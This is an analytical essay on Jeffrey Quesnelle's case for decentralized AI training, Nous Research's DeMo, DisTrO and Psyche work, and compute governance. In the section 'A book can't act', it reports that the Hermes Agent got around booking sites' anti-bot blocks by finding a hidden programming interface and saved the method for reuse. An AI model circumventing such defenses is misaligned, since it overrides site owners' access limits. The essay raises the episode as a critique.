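# Jeffrey Quesnelle on decentralized training, compute concentration and AI governance

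## Why Quesnelle wanted to train models on scattered GPUs (2022 to 2024)

Decentralized training means training one AI model over the internet on hardware that belongs to many independent owners. For most large models, one company instead gathers thousands of GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) and runs them together in a data center. Jeffrey Quesnelle, a programmer in Detroit and co-founder of the open-source AI company Nous Research, has argued since 2024 that scattered owners could pool their GPUs so that a few rich companies don't have to control AI. His argument also matters for policy because several of the main ideas for regulating AI assume that large models are trained in a small number of large data centers.

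Quesnelle worked for almost twenty years on automotive technology, mainly the security of in-car networks, before moving into cryptocurrency, according to the biography that the host cites in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 841 transcript* (2025). His website lists a 2015 book on automotive Ethernet and a master's thesis on how anonymous the cryptocurrency Zcash is. He came to language models through a hobby project, software for choose-your-own-adventure stories, which kept running into limits on how much text the models of the day could handle. In a March 2025 interview, *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind* (2025), he recalls that he halved the numbers Meta's Llama model uses to track each word's position and found that the model could then handle about twice as much text. After he posted the trick on Reddit, he was invited to a private Discord group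 of about thirty open-source researchers, which became Nous Research. Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, dates the volunteer group to 2022. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* dates the company to 2023 and names Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Ryan Teknium and Shivani Mitra as its founders.

Sources differ on Quesnelle's title. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, online by April 2025, lists him as chief technology officer. TWiT introduced him as chief executive in October 2025, and the undated notes to a Real Vision podcast also give that title. In 2026 the podcast Practical AI introduced him as chief technology officer, and his own website gave the same title that August. Chief technology officer is better supported, because both the company and Quesnelle himself use it. It's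 unclear whether he served as chief executive for a while in between or whether TWiT and Real Vision got it wrong.

### What training consumes, and why it happens in one building

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of making a language model. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software compares the prediction with the real text and computes the gradient, a list with one small correction for every parameter in the model. It applies the corrections and repeats the process with the next batch of text, working through much of the text on the public internet.

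Training a large model on one GPU would take far too long, so developers split the work across many. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes different text, so each computes a different gradient. The GPUs then have to combine their gradients before the next step, or the copies drift apart. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) begins its account of how large-scale training usually works with this sharing of gradients.

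Gradients are slow to send over home connections because they have as many entries as the model has parameters. For a fairly small model of 10 billion parameters, with each entry stored in two bytes, every GPU has to send 20 gigabytes at every step. Data centers use special links for this, which Quesnelle puts at 400 or 800 gigabits per second. At 400, the transfer takes 0.4 seconds. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, it takes about 27 minutes. In a run of 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take about 11 hours over the data center link and five years over the home connection. Larger models require even more communication because they don't fit on one GPU, so the GPUs that hold the pieces must also exchange data within each step.

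So developers put identical GPUs close together and connect them with expensive wiring, and few can afford to do this. Speaking to Practical AI, Quesnelle guessed that Meta had spent between $200 million and $400 million on its Llama 4 model. Even if his guess is only roughly right, that is more than the total of about $70 million that Nous had raised by April 2025, going by the funding rounds Schwartz lists.

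The same concentration makes compute attractive to regulators. Ideas and datasets are easy to copy and hard to count, whereas a data center with 20,000 GPUs uses a lot of electricity, gets its chips from a handful of suppliers, and has an identifiable owner. Overseeing AI through its chips and data centers is called compute governance, and its tools include compute thresholds, licensing and export controls. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. Licensing requires a company to get a government's permission before it runs a large data center or trains a large model. Export controls forbid the sale of certain chips to certain countries or buyers, or require a permit for it. All three are much easier to enforce when one identifiable owner has the hardware in one place.

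### The argument, premise by premise

Quesnelle set out his reasoning most compactly in September 2024, on a podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Peng, Quesnelle and Midha (2024), in *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models*, published the passage. With some help from his later interviews it comes to this:

1. Compute is the bottleneck. The text that models learn from is mostly the public internet, which anyone can collect. What Nous lacked was hardware: "we don't have 20,000 H100s" (the H100 was Nvidia's standard chip for training at the time).
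2. Open-source developers depend on Meta's goodwill. They built on Llama because Meta gave its parameters away, and Meta could stop. "What if we don't get Llama 4?"
3. Willing people own GPUs. Nous had "a giant activated community" who would contribute their chips and their electricity if they had a way to.
4. Only the internet connects these people, so a method that needs data-center cables is of no use to them.
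5. The obstacle is therefore technical, and it is bandwidth. Solve "that one technical problem" and the community can train its own Llama 4.

All five are factual claims that somebody could check, and they don't hold up equally well.

Compute was clearly a bottleneck for Nous, but it may not have been the main one. Pooling GPUs doesn't relieve a shortage of skilled researchers. Quesnelle told TWiT that a team of experts still has to design the model and curate the data, and that large companies now pay the best researchers like football stars. In 2026 he told Practical AI that GPUs are one part of the problem and human brains are another.

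Quesnelle's worry about Llama predates the podcast. In the March 2025 interview he says that it began before Llama 3 came out, and that Nous then spent about a year on the technology. The first report on its method appeared in August 2024, which would put the start of the project in 2023. Meta did go on to release Llama 4, but by his account it made some design mistakes, the model came out badly, and the company had to question what it was getting for the money. Meta thus faltered as a supplier much as he had feared, but open-source developers were not left "dead in the water", as he had said in 2024 they would be. Chinese companies, most visibly DeepSeek, published strong models with open weights (parameters that anyone may download, run and modify), and Quesnelle reports that Nvidia has promised something like $20 billion for open models from the West. He thinks Nvidia is a more dependable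 backer than Meta, since every open model sells more of its chips. Open-source developers still depend on some large company having a reason to be generous, so his premise about dependence holds, though the problem is less urgent.

In 2024, the evidence that owners would be willing to contribute their GPUs was mostly enthusiasm. The host on TWiT put the Discord community at 15,000 people. If every one of them had contributed a good gaming card, Nous would have had fewer chips than the 20,000 it wanted, and much weaker ones. Perhaps for this reason, the premise changed. Malhotra told Schwartz in April 2025 that people would offer their idle hardware "less as a donation but more as a transaction", and that the network would at first admit only those with access to data centers. By October, Quesnelle was talking about idle chips in commercial data centers around the world. The later plan is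 a more plausible source of serious compute, though it relies on businesses that expect payment rather than volunteers.

That change also weakens the claim about the internet. The claim is true almost by definition for hobbyists, but a firm that owns two data centers can connect them with a fast private line. Quesnelle calls this kind of hybrid the easiest application of his method.

Bandwidth was one of several problems, and Nous tried to solve it with DeMo and DisTrO, the training methods it made public in 2024. Quesnelle says in the March 2025 interview that each participant still has to hold the whole model in fast memory, which for the largest models takes more than one of Nvidia's multi-GPU servers. Strangers on the internet may also cheat or drop out halfway through, so Nous built a separate network, Psyche, to coordinate them.

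### Why spread it at all?

If all five premises are true, people could train large models on scattered GPUs. To conclude that they should, the argument also needs the premise that the world is better off when many people have powerful AI than when a few do. Nous Research states this premise as its mission, AI for the many and not for "the privileged few". VentureBeat's *This could change everything* quotes an August 2024 company post, which adds that research goes faster when no single company manages the training.

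Quesnelle defends the premise most fully in the October 2025 conversation with TWiT (the transcript is machine-generated, so the exact wording is a little uncertain). He compares AI to the printing press. Before printing spread written knowledge, a small class held most of it and used it to keep power over everyone else. More people presumably learned to make firebombs because of printing, but he still doesn't think the press was a net loss for humanity. He calls a large inequality in access to information "a place where power can accumulate".

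In the same conversation he says "I'm not a doomer", and then that he may be one in a different direction. Stories about an AI that destroys the world strike him as science fiction. The danger he takes seriously is what people do to themselves with AI, such as retreating from one another into echo chambers. He had been less dismissive seven months earlier, in the March 2025 interview. He called himself undecided about superintelligence, granted that a machine smarter than people at everything would foresee any attempt to unplug it, and said that he would worry more if he were a materialist. He is a devout Catholic and believes that things will ultimately come out right. His faith explains his confidence but offers little reassurance to readers who don't share it.

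In the March interview, Quesnelle also makes a harder-edged case for spreading AI. He argues that whoever first builds an AI that can improve itself may be able to dictate to everyone else, as the United States could for a time with the atomic bomb. Society can restrict the technology and hope the right people control it, or let everybody have it, as America did with firearms. He prefers the second, partly because he distrusts arrangements that rely on somebody's good character: "What if I get hit by a bus and someone else takes over?" This reason seems to me the strongest part of his case, and it doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence.

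His reason for thinking the first option hopeless is much weaker. He says a bomb needs rare physical materials that governments can guard, whereas "you can't control matrix multiplication". That is true of the mathematics, but his own argument starts from the premise that compute is scarce, and a scarce physical input that comes from few factories is the kind of thing a government can control. It is hard to argue both that compute is scarce and that governments can't control it, unless pooling GPUs works so well that the scarcity stops mattering.

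The printing-press argument also doesn't justify pooling GPUs by itself. Open weights give wide access to a model no matter who trained it or where, so if Meta had kept releasing excellent Llama models indefinitely, the argument would not have required scattered chips. The worry about Llama 4 connects the two, because people who want open models must be able to make them if the companies stop.

### A book can't act

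The obvious reply to the printing-press comparison is that a person has to act on the information in a book, while a capable model can act itself. When the TWiT host brought up Molotov cocktails, Quesnelle answered that the recipe is already on Google. That is a fair answer about recipes, but it doesn't address a model that finds a vulnerability in a hospital's software and exploits it.

Quesnelle's later work strengthens the objection, because it includes software that can get around barriers, as a printed book cannot. In 2026 he described to Practical AI the "harness", the software around a model that lets it run code and browse the web, as a body for the model's brain. Nous gives away a harness called Hermes Agent. While on an airplane, he once asked it to book a restaurant in Las Vegas, a low-stakes task. The booking sites' defenses against automated visitors blocked it at first. After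 thirty or forty-five minutes it found the programming interface behind one site, got the data it needed, and saved the method for next time.

He answered on TWiT that safety work goes best in the open. He argued that letting everyone inspect AI, as Linux does with its source code, produces a more secure system than developing it behind closed doors and telling the public "trust me bro". He limited this claim to the near term and conceded that whether people can control AI in the long run is a real question. Openness does let outsiders find problems that a company would miss or hide, but the comparison with Linux fails when it comes to fixing them. When Linux developers find a security hole, they send out a fix and most machines install it. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and an attacker can deliberately keep using the flawed version.

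His second answer, in the March 2025 interview, meets the objection more directly. He would make people liable for what their AI does, as the law does with dogs: "If your dog bites somebody, you're responsible." Anyone who deploys an AI would then have good reason to be careful, and the police would hunt down those who weren't, as they do with people who drive to another city to commit a crime. Liability should work tolerably well when a court can trace the harm and the culprit can pay for it, but it does little when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for or nobody can find the owner. It also puts the whole duty on whoever deploys a model and none on whoever trains it, while compute thresholds and data center licenses take effect before deployment.

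## Cutting the data that GPUs must exchange: DeMo and DisTrO (2024)

Nous started with the gradients that machines exchange in data parallelism. In this simple arrangement, every machine holds a full copy of the model, and they have to average their gradients at every step.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has a simple formula for the cost. Each machine sends and receives one 32-bit number per parameter, and a typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second. For a model with 15 billion parameters:

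2 × 15 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second = 16,000 seconds

That is about 4.4 hours for one step. Over a run of 11,000 steps, exchanging data would take five and a half years. Compressing the gradients a thousandfold would cut that to 16 seconds per step and about two days for the whole run.

### How DeMo works

DeMo, short for decoupled momentum optimization, is the algorithm Nous published for this purpose. Bowen Peng, Quesnelle and Diederik Kingma, a co-inventor of the widely used Adam training algorithm, put out the first version in 2024. Three researchers at the University of Texas at Austin joined them for the current one. As Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, describe it, each machine goes through the following steps:

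1. It computes a gradient G from its own batch of text and sends nothing yet.
2. It updates its momentum: M = βM + (1 − β)G. The momentum M is a running average of the machine's recent gradients, with one entry per parameter, and it smooths out the noise of single batches. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old average survives each step (0.999 in the main experiments). In ordinary data parallelism all machines share the same momentum. In DeMo each keeps its own, hence "decoupled".
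3. It cuts M into blocks of 64 by 64 entries and applies the discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG images. The 4,096 entries of a block become 4,096 coefficients, each of which measures how strongly one fixed wave pattern is present. The transform is reversible, so nothing is lost at this point.
4. It picks the k largest coefficients in each block, ignoring their signs, and sends only those. Call them Q. In the experiments k ranges from 1 to 32.
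5. It turns Q back into ordinary entries and subtracts them from its momentum: M = M − α × inverse(Q). The number α, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much of the sent part to remove.
6. It averages the coefficients from all the machines, reverses the transform to get a combined momentum M\*, and updates the parameters X: X = X − η(sign(M\*) + λX). Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and λ is a slight pull toward zero. Taking the sign means that every parameter moves up or down by the same amount, apart from that pull.

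Because every machine applies the same update, the copies of the model stay identical even though the momenta differ. (The paper's pseudocode adds G in step 2 without the factor 1 − β. This only multiplies M by a constant, which changes neither the choice of coefficients nor the signs.)

The subtraction in step 5 makes such heavy selection workable. Suppose a block has just two coefficients, k is 1, and old momentum doesn't fade. The first coefficient grows by 10 at every step and the second by 3. Without subtraction, they reach 10 and 3, then 20 and 6, and the machine always sends the first. With full subtraction, the first drops back to zero each time the machine sends it, while the second builds up to 3, 6, 9 and then 12. At the fourth step the second is larger, so the machine sends all 12, including the 9 built up over the earlier steps. Peng and colleagues found that training suffered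 without subtraction because the machines kept sending much the same coefficients. Subtracting only a fifth of the sent part (α = 0.2) worked better than subtracting all of it.

In the March 2025 interview, Quesnelle compares the method to JPEG ("literally the same math") and explains it by fast-moving and slow-moving frequencies in the gradients. Both do use the cosine transform, but the frequencies may not be why the method works. When Peng and colleagues replaced the cosine transform with a random rotation of each block, which has no frequencies, the results got marginally better. Using no transform was clearly worse. A transform seems to help because each coefficient nudges many parameters a little, whereas an untransformed entry changes only one. The team kept the cosine transform because it takes less computation.

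### What DeMo saves, and at what cost

Peng and colleagues trained models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of Dolma, a public text collection, using 64 H100 GPUs. They compared DeMo with AdamW, the standard training algorithm, in which GPUs exchange full gradients. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Traffic is the data each GPU sends per step.

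| Method | Loss, 300M model | Traffic, 300M model | Loss, 1B model | Traffic, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.98 | 636.9 MB | 2.73 | 2,416.6 MB |
| DeMo, k = 32 | 2.87 | 29.9 MB | 2.63 | 110.3 MB |
| DeMo, k = 8 | 2.88 | 7.5 MB | 2.64 | 27.6 MB |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 2.93 | 1.9 MB | 2.71 | 6.9 MB |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 2.97 | 0.9 MB | 2.76 | 3.4 MB |

With k at 8, DeMo sends about 85 times less data than AdamW and appears to train a better model. I wouldn't put much weight on the apparent improvement, because AdamW ran at its recommended learning rates; searching for better ones over such long runs would have taken too much compute. When the team did tune AdamW thoroughly, on the 300M model and far less text, it beat DeMo at an equal number of steps. So the compression probably reduces quality somewhat, but the loss doesn't show in the longer runs because the AdamW baseline is weak.

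Traffic also falls by less than the number of values sent. A machine that sends 8 coefficients out of 4,096 sends 512 times fewer values, but each coefficient must be sent with its position in the block. The traffic figures work out to about 12 bytes per coefficient, compared with 2 bytes per entry for the full gradient.

A bigger limitation is that the data each machine receives grows with the number of machines, because each machine picks its own coefficients and needs those of all the others. For k = 32 and eight machines, Peng and colleagues put the reduction at 128 times for data sent but only 16 times for data received. By the same count, with 128 machines there would be no reduction in data received.

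This makes the 16 seconds calculated above an underestimate. With 32 machines and thousandfold compression, each machine sends 60 megabytes but receives 31 packets of that size, which takes about four minutes at 60 megabits per second. Home connections usually download faster than they upload, so the real delay would be shorter. A central server could combine the coefficients and return a single sign per parameter, as in the paper's pseudocode. Each machine's download then wouldn't grow with the number of machines, but for 15 billion parameters it would be 1.9 gigabytes, which also takes about four minutes.

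Peng and colleagues therefore describe DeMo as a method mainly for a few data centers, each acting as one large worker. This is quite different from the plan for a community of GPU owners to build their own Llama 4 if Meta stopped.

A group at the University of Southern Denmark, independent of Nous, ran into the same limit. Their paper *FlexDeMo* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) removed DeMo's requirement that the whole model fit on one GPU. Each GPU inside a machine holds a piece of the model, and DeMo compresses only the traffic between machines. They tested this on a small language model with two machines and a link of 100 megabits per second. A step took 0.96 seconds with the heaviest compression and 11.35 seconds with AdamW. The lightest compression was slower than AdamW without compression, at 21.29 seconds per step.

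*DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), the later version of this work, moved to a model with a billion parameters. On two machines, training ran about 2.6 times faster than with AdamW and reached a lower loss. On 64 machines with four GPUs each, DeMo's loss was nearly as good as AdamW's, but the run was substantially slower, which From and colleagues attributed to every machine having to gather data from every other. The group used supercomputers with links of around 200 gigabits per second, where full gradients are quick to send, so DeMo could still be faster on slow connections. They also tried choosing the entries at random. Machines that share a random seed choose the same positions and don't need to send them, which roughly halved the traffic compared with DeMo. On 64 machines this was about 64% faster than AdamW, though the model learned less well.

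### Exchanging rarely instead of exchanging less

A year before DeMo, Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) took a different approach in *DiLoCo*. Each worker, which may be a whole cluster of GPUs, trains its own copy of the model alone for several hundred steps, then computes how much its parameters have changed since the last exchange. The workers average these changes, and a second optimizer with its own momentum treats the average as one large gradient and updates a shared model. Every worker copies the shared model and starts the next round. Unlike in similar earlier methods, each worker keeps its own optimizer's state from round to round, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) points out.

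In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters with 500 steps between exchanges. Its perplexity, another measure of prediction error, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a conventional run with the same compute and an exchange at every step. With 1,000 steps between exchanges, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than with 50. The largest model in the study had only 400 million parameters.

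For the 15-billion-parameter model, a DiLoCo exchange would still take 4.4 hours at 60 megabits per second, because the workers send full-size updates. Spread over 500 steps, that is 32 seconds per step, the same order of magnitude as with thousandfold compression. DiLoCo's copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and it loses efficiency as workers are added. DeMo keeps the copies identical but needs a connection at every step. Peng and colleagues report that DeMo reached lower perplexity than DiLoCo at comparable compression with eight workers, but their compression ratios seem to count coefficients without their positions, which favors DeMo. Epoch AI notes that developers can combine the two approaches by exchanging rarely and compressing what they send.

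### DisTrO and the claim of 1,000 to 10,000

DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet) is Nous's name for the wider family of methods, and Nous calls DeMo its "seed algorithm". The company announced DisTrO in August 2024, before publishing how it worked. In the DisTrO report, Peng and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 32 H100s, once with AdamW and once with DisTrO. The DisTrO run ended with a slightly lower loss (2.373 against 2.449) but took 19.8 hours instead of 17.1. With DisTrO, each machine received 86.8 megabytes per step instead of 74.4 gigabytes, a reduction by a factor of 857.

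That number depends heavily on the baseline. The 74.4 gigabytes equal 31 gradients of 2.4 gigabytes each, which is what a machine would receive if the other 31 all sent it their full gradients. Data centers don't usually work this way. In the common ring method, machines add gradients together as they pass them along, and each receives a little under two gradients' worth, here about 4.7 gigabytes, however many machines take part. Compared with the ring method, DisTrO cut the data each machine received by a factor of about 54. The 857 figure fairly describes the reduction in a single machine's message, which shrank from 2.4 gigabytes to 2.8 megabytes.

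Nous has advertised even larger reductions. Willison (2024), in *NousResearch/DisTrO*, quotes the company's promise of "three to four orders of magnitude", and the abstract of the DisTrO report by Peng and colleagues claims four to five. The later Psyche announcement from Nous Research claims a reduction of 1,000 to 10,000 times "in every step of a training run". But the DisTrO report supports 10,000 only for fine-tuning, the smaller stage of training that follows pre-training. For pre-training, it says 1,000 to 3,000 may be possible, based on preliminary tests.

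In the DeMo paper's experiments, cutting the data sent by more than 1,000 times noticeably raised the loss. On the 300M model, the loss rose to 3.06 with about 1,400 times less data than AdamW, and to 3.16 with about 2,800 times less. Even untuned AdamW reached 2.98. The "thousand-to-one reduction" Quesnelle cited in the March 2025 interview is close to the 857 for a single message, but more than ten times the 85 in the DeMo paper's abstract. Nous suggested in 2024 that larger models might tolerate heavier compression. DeMo's results at two model sizes show no sign of this, since at k = 1 the smaller model just about matched AdamW and the larger one fell slightly behind.

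### The 15-billion-parameter run

In December 2024, Nous Research streamed the training of a 15-billion-parameter model live on a website. Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster supplied the hardware. VentureBeat, reporting during the run, described H100s and a map of sites in the United States and Europe. According to Nous, the run passed 11,000 steps, sped up when new machines joined, and continued unharmed when individual machines failed.

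The run is good evidence that distant data centers can train a model of this size together, which is the use proposed in the DeMo paper. It doesn't show whether home computers could do the same. VentureBeat lists less specialized hardware as something still to explore, and a gaming card could not have held the model, because the parameters alone take 30 gigabytes at two bytes each and Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24. The suppliers were established companies, so the run didn't test how well the system handles strangers who cheat. Neither account gives the traffic per step or the loss of the same model trained in one building, so we can't tell from them how much the compression reduced traffic or how it affected the model's quality. Nous next tried to train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on Psyche.

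## How much computing power has been pooled (2025 to 2026)

Compression lets distant machines train one model together, and Nous built Psyche to coordinate them. Psyche was meant to let GPU owners lend idle machines and take them back when a paying job came along.

### How a run on Psyche works

A program called the coordinator runs each training run. It sits on Solana, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many independent computers keep in common. The coordinator stores the list of participants and the state of the run. The machines send their compressed gradients directly to one another. As Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes it, training proceeds in blocks of, say, 500 steps, which Nous calls epochs:

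1. The coordinator waits until enough machines have connected.
2. Each machine downloads the current model, either from the model-sharing site Hugging Face or from other participants.
3. The coordinator supplies a random number that settles which machine trains on which data and which machines act as witnesses.
4. Each machine computes its update and sends it to the others. It starts on the next step while the updates from the last one are still arriving.
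5. The witnesses report to the coordinator whose updates they received.
6. At the end of the epoch some machines save the model, and owners can join or leave.

An owner who disconnects a machine in the middle of an epoch does little harm. The other machines report that it has stopped responding, the coordinator drops it, and the network trains on that machine's share of the data again.

Witnesses provide evidence that a machine sent an update, but the machine could have made up the numbers in it. Each witness submits a Bloom filter, a compact record of the updates it has received, which occasionally includes one that never arrived. Galaxy Research, part of a crypto investment firm, describes the digital fingerprint attached to each update as proof that the work was done correctly, but the fingerprint only identifies what the machine sent.

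To catch a cheat, another machine has to repeat the calculation. But two honest machines get slightly different results from the same data, because GPUs round differently and, in practice, the copies of the model aren't quite identical. Psyche therefore has to tolerate some difference. Too strict a tolerance would exclude honest participants, while too loose a one would let an attacker push the model a little at every step. Nous was testing three similarity measures together, since an attacker could fool any one of them, and it called a practical check "still an open problem". LambdaClass, a software company that helped build Psyche, also wrote in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that the developers were still exploring the measures.

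When Nous Research announced the test network, it said that it would screen GPU owners at first and open the network to everyone over time. In the meantime, Nous chose the participants, picked the models and data for its own runs, and decided when to stop them. The company says that Psyche's runs have "no human intermediary". That fairly describes how the machines coordinate from one step to the next, but people at Nous made the larger decisions.

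Contributors were to earn points for work that the network had verified and exchange the points for crypto tokens held by a second program, the treasurer. According to Galaxy Research, no training run had used this system by about September 2025. Paying strangers also gives them a reason to fake their work, so the system depends on checking it, which is still an unsolved problem.

### Why Nous used a blockchain

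Quesnelle told TWiT in October 2025 that Nous needed the machines to agree on the state of a run without a "master computer," to avoid a single point of failure. He added that crypto is the easiest way to pay the owner of a GPU in Canada or Mexico.

Protection from accidents is a weak reason by itself to run the coordinator on a blockchain, since companies routinely use several servers to keep services running through failures. A blockchain also makes it harder for anyone to switch the coordinator off on purpose. Quesnelle had this in mind too, and mentioned a future in which every data center might need a license. But as long as Nous decides which machines may take part, anyone who wants to stop a run can put pressure on Nous.

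Quesnelle acknowledged that raising capital was also part of the reason for using a blockchain. Paradigm, a venture capital firm that specializes in crypto, led a $50 million investment in Nous in April 2025. According to Malhotra, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), the research team, many of whom knew the crypto business, initially opposed adding a blockchain but changed its mind after a breakthrough in decentralized training. Galaxy Research expected the payment system to play a central role in distributing a future Nous token. If Nous issues one, the company and its backers stand to gain from a network that runs on tokens, whether or not the engineering requires tokens.

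### Consilience and what followed

Nous began training Consilience in May 2025 and planned to use 20 trillion tokens. Each participant had to hold the whole 40-billion-parameter model, which in practice required a server with eight of Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Galaxy Research puts the price of one such chip at $30,000 or more, so eight would cost at least $240,000. Owners of the gaming PCs that LambdaClass had written about could not have joined this run. Nous does not name the suppliers of the GPUs in either of its two posts describing Consilience.

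After the loss jumped several times during the run, the team went back to the last healthy version of the model and added a safeguard that skips any update far outside the normal range. The Psyche Foundation page on Hugging Face shows the last update to a Consilience model on August 14, 2025.

Nous then ended the run, long before 20 trillion tokens by the look of it. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever by parameters and by data, and says that the company was moving "from provability to performance". It doesn't say how many tokens the model had processed, but an upper limit follows from the compute. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the full plan required:

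6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized runs, including Consilience, used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even at the top of that range, Consilience would have processed about 2.5 trillion tokens, an eighth of the number planned, so it was far from finished as a replacement for Llama. The run was still a useful test of the network, and the loss spikes were the kind of problem a test should reveal.

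Psyche next hosted several smaller runs in parallel, which Nous used to compare mixtures of training data for a future model. The 4-billion-parameter models that appeared on the Hugging Face page after Consilience seem to come from these runs.

The most practical result was Hermes 4.3, a model with 36 billion parameters. Nous Research calls it the first production model it post-trained entirely on Psyche. (Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, teaches a finished base model to follow instructions and reason.) Nous post-trained the model twice, once conventionally and once on 24 Psyche nodes in data centers connected by the open internet. It reports that the Psyche run was about as fast, because the machines could exchange all their data while computing, and that the resulting model did better on a set of tests. The two runs used different optimizers, so the better scores may have little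 to do with where the machines were located. Still, this is the best evidence that Psyche can do useful work. Nous also published the conventional version so that others could compare the two.

Together, the nodes processed 144,000 tokens per second, which required about 3 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate, training Consilience as originally planned would have taken nearly five years.

By 2026 Nous was growing through a different product, its free Hermes Agent software. In July, 茄子 (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report in *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿* that Nous was negotiating to raise at least $75 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, up from $1 billion in April 2025. On one day in May, Hermes Agent had used 271 billion tokens through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, more than any other application there. In October, Dina (2026) reported in *Nous Research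 raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* that the company had raised $90 million. Quesnelle had told TWiT in 2025 that the investors' money was going into training infrastructure, but the stated purpose of the new money was to develop Hermes and sell it to businesses. It's unclear how much training anyone was still doing on Psyche by late 2026.

### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI examined the field of decentralized training, including Nous's competitors Prime Intellect and Pluralis Research. It found that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than was used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network was Templar, which the company Covenant AI ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors in its own currency. The table compares computing speeds. The Hermes figure is calculated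 from Nous's token count, and the others are Epoch AI's.

| Pool of machines | FLOP per second | Share of the Microsoft site |
|---|---|---|
| Psyche, training Hermes 4.3 | 3 × 10^16 | 0.01% |
| Templar, late 2025 | 9 × 10^17 | 0.3% |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10^18 | 0.8% |
| Microsoft's data center near Atlanta | 3 × 10^20 | 100% |

The computing power used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would close in about five and a half years.

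The trend started from almost nothing, though, and it can only continue if the networks add enough hardware. Epoch AI uses two comparisons to estimate how large they could become. The first is Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, which simulates proteins on people's own computers. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3. The second is Bitcoin's network, which uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

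Both comparisons make pooled training look more promising than it is. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that protein simulation is very different from training a model, so the speeds aren't directly comparable. Folding@home's peak came mostly from about 280,000 GPUs, averaging around 8 × 10^12 FLOP per second each. A modest gaming card runs at that speed and could not have joined the Consilience run. Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them in money they can spend, but Psyche had not yet paid anyone this way.

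Taking the two together, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute, so the current rate of growth could last three to six years. That duration doesn't seem to follow from the figures, because at 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. Better chips would raise the limit somewhat, but on these figures the networks would probably reach it well before they caught up with the frontier. Epoch AI's main conclusion, that they won't reach the frontier this decade, holds either way.

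Adding machines also makes each of them less useful. With DiLoCo, in which machines exchange updates only rarely, a run on eight machines needs 1.5 times as much compute as a run on one to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 machines would need about 6 times the compute of a centralized run. Nobody has tested this at such a scale. The penalty looks tolerable at the sizes people have tried. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, scores about as well as a conventional model that took similar compute. But that conventional model has only 1.5 billion parameters, which helps to explain why Kryś and colleagues find that decentralized models do poorly for their size.

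Engineers have removed much of the obstacle that Quesnelle named in 2024, slow connections, but the networks still don't have enough chips. INTELLECT-1 used only simple methods to save bandwidth. By Epoch AI's estimates, better compression would allow a run with 64 times as much compute, and sending data during the calculations would allow another fourfold increase. Together, these would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, far larger than anything the networks have done but still some 40 times short of the frontier in late 2025. Epoch AI expects further savings and doubts that bandwidth will be the limit.

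Templar went further than Psyche by letting anyone join and paying contributors. Its validators test whether each contributor's update improves the model, which avoids repeating the work exactly, and contributors with better records earn more. In September 2025 it began training what Epoch AI describes as a 72-billion-parameter model. The run was complete by March 2026, and the team has since left Bittensor. If the team followed the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, training took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That would make the model larger than Consilience, but it would have used no more compute than Epoch AI's upper figure for 2025. The team's departure suggests that a network open to everyone can depend heavily on the few people who organize the training.

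### Idle chips and available chips

Quesnelle argues that the chips needed to relieve the shortage already exist. He told TWiT that the large cloud companies use only about 50% of their GPU capacity, because customers reserve chips in advance and pay for them whether or not they use them. He gave no source for the number. Nous also said in its announcement of Psyche that idle compute in data centers "grows daily", but gave no figure.

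It isn't clear what the 50% measures. Some GPUs have no customer, and some have a customer who isn't using them. Others are busy but run well below their top speed, which is normal. Epoch AI assumes that even a frontier training run gets only 30% of its chips' theoretical performance. A network can't use the spare capacity of a GPU that is running somebody else's job.

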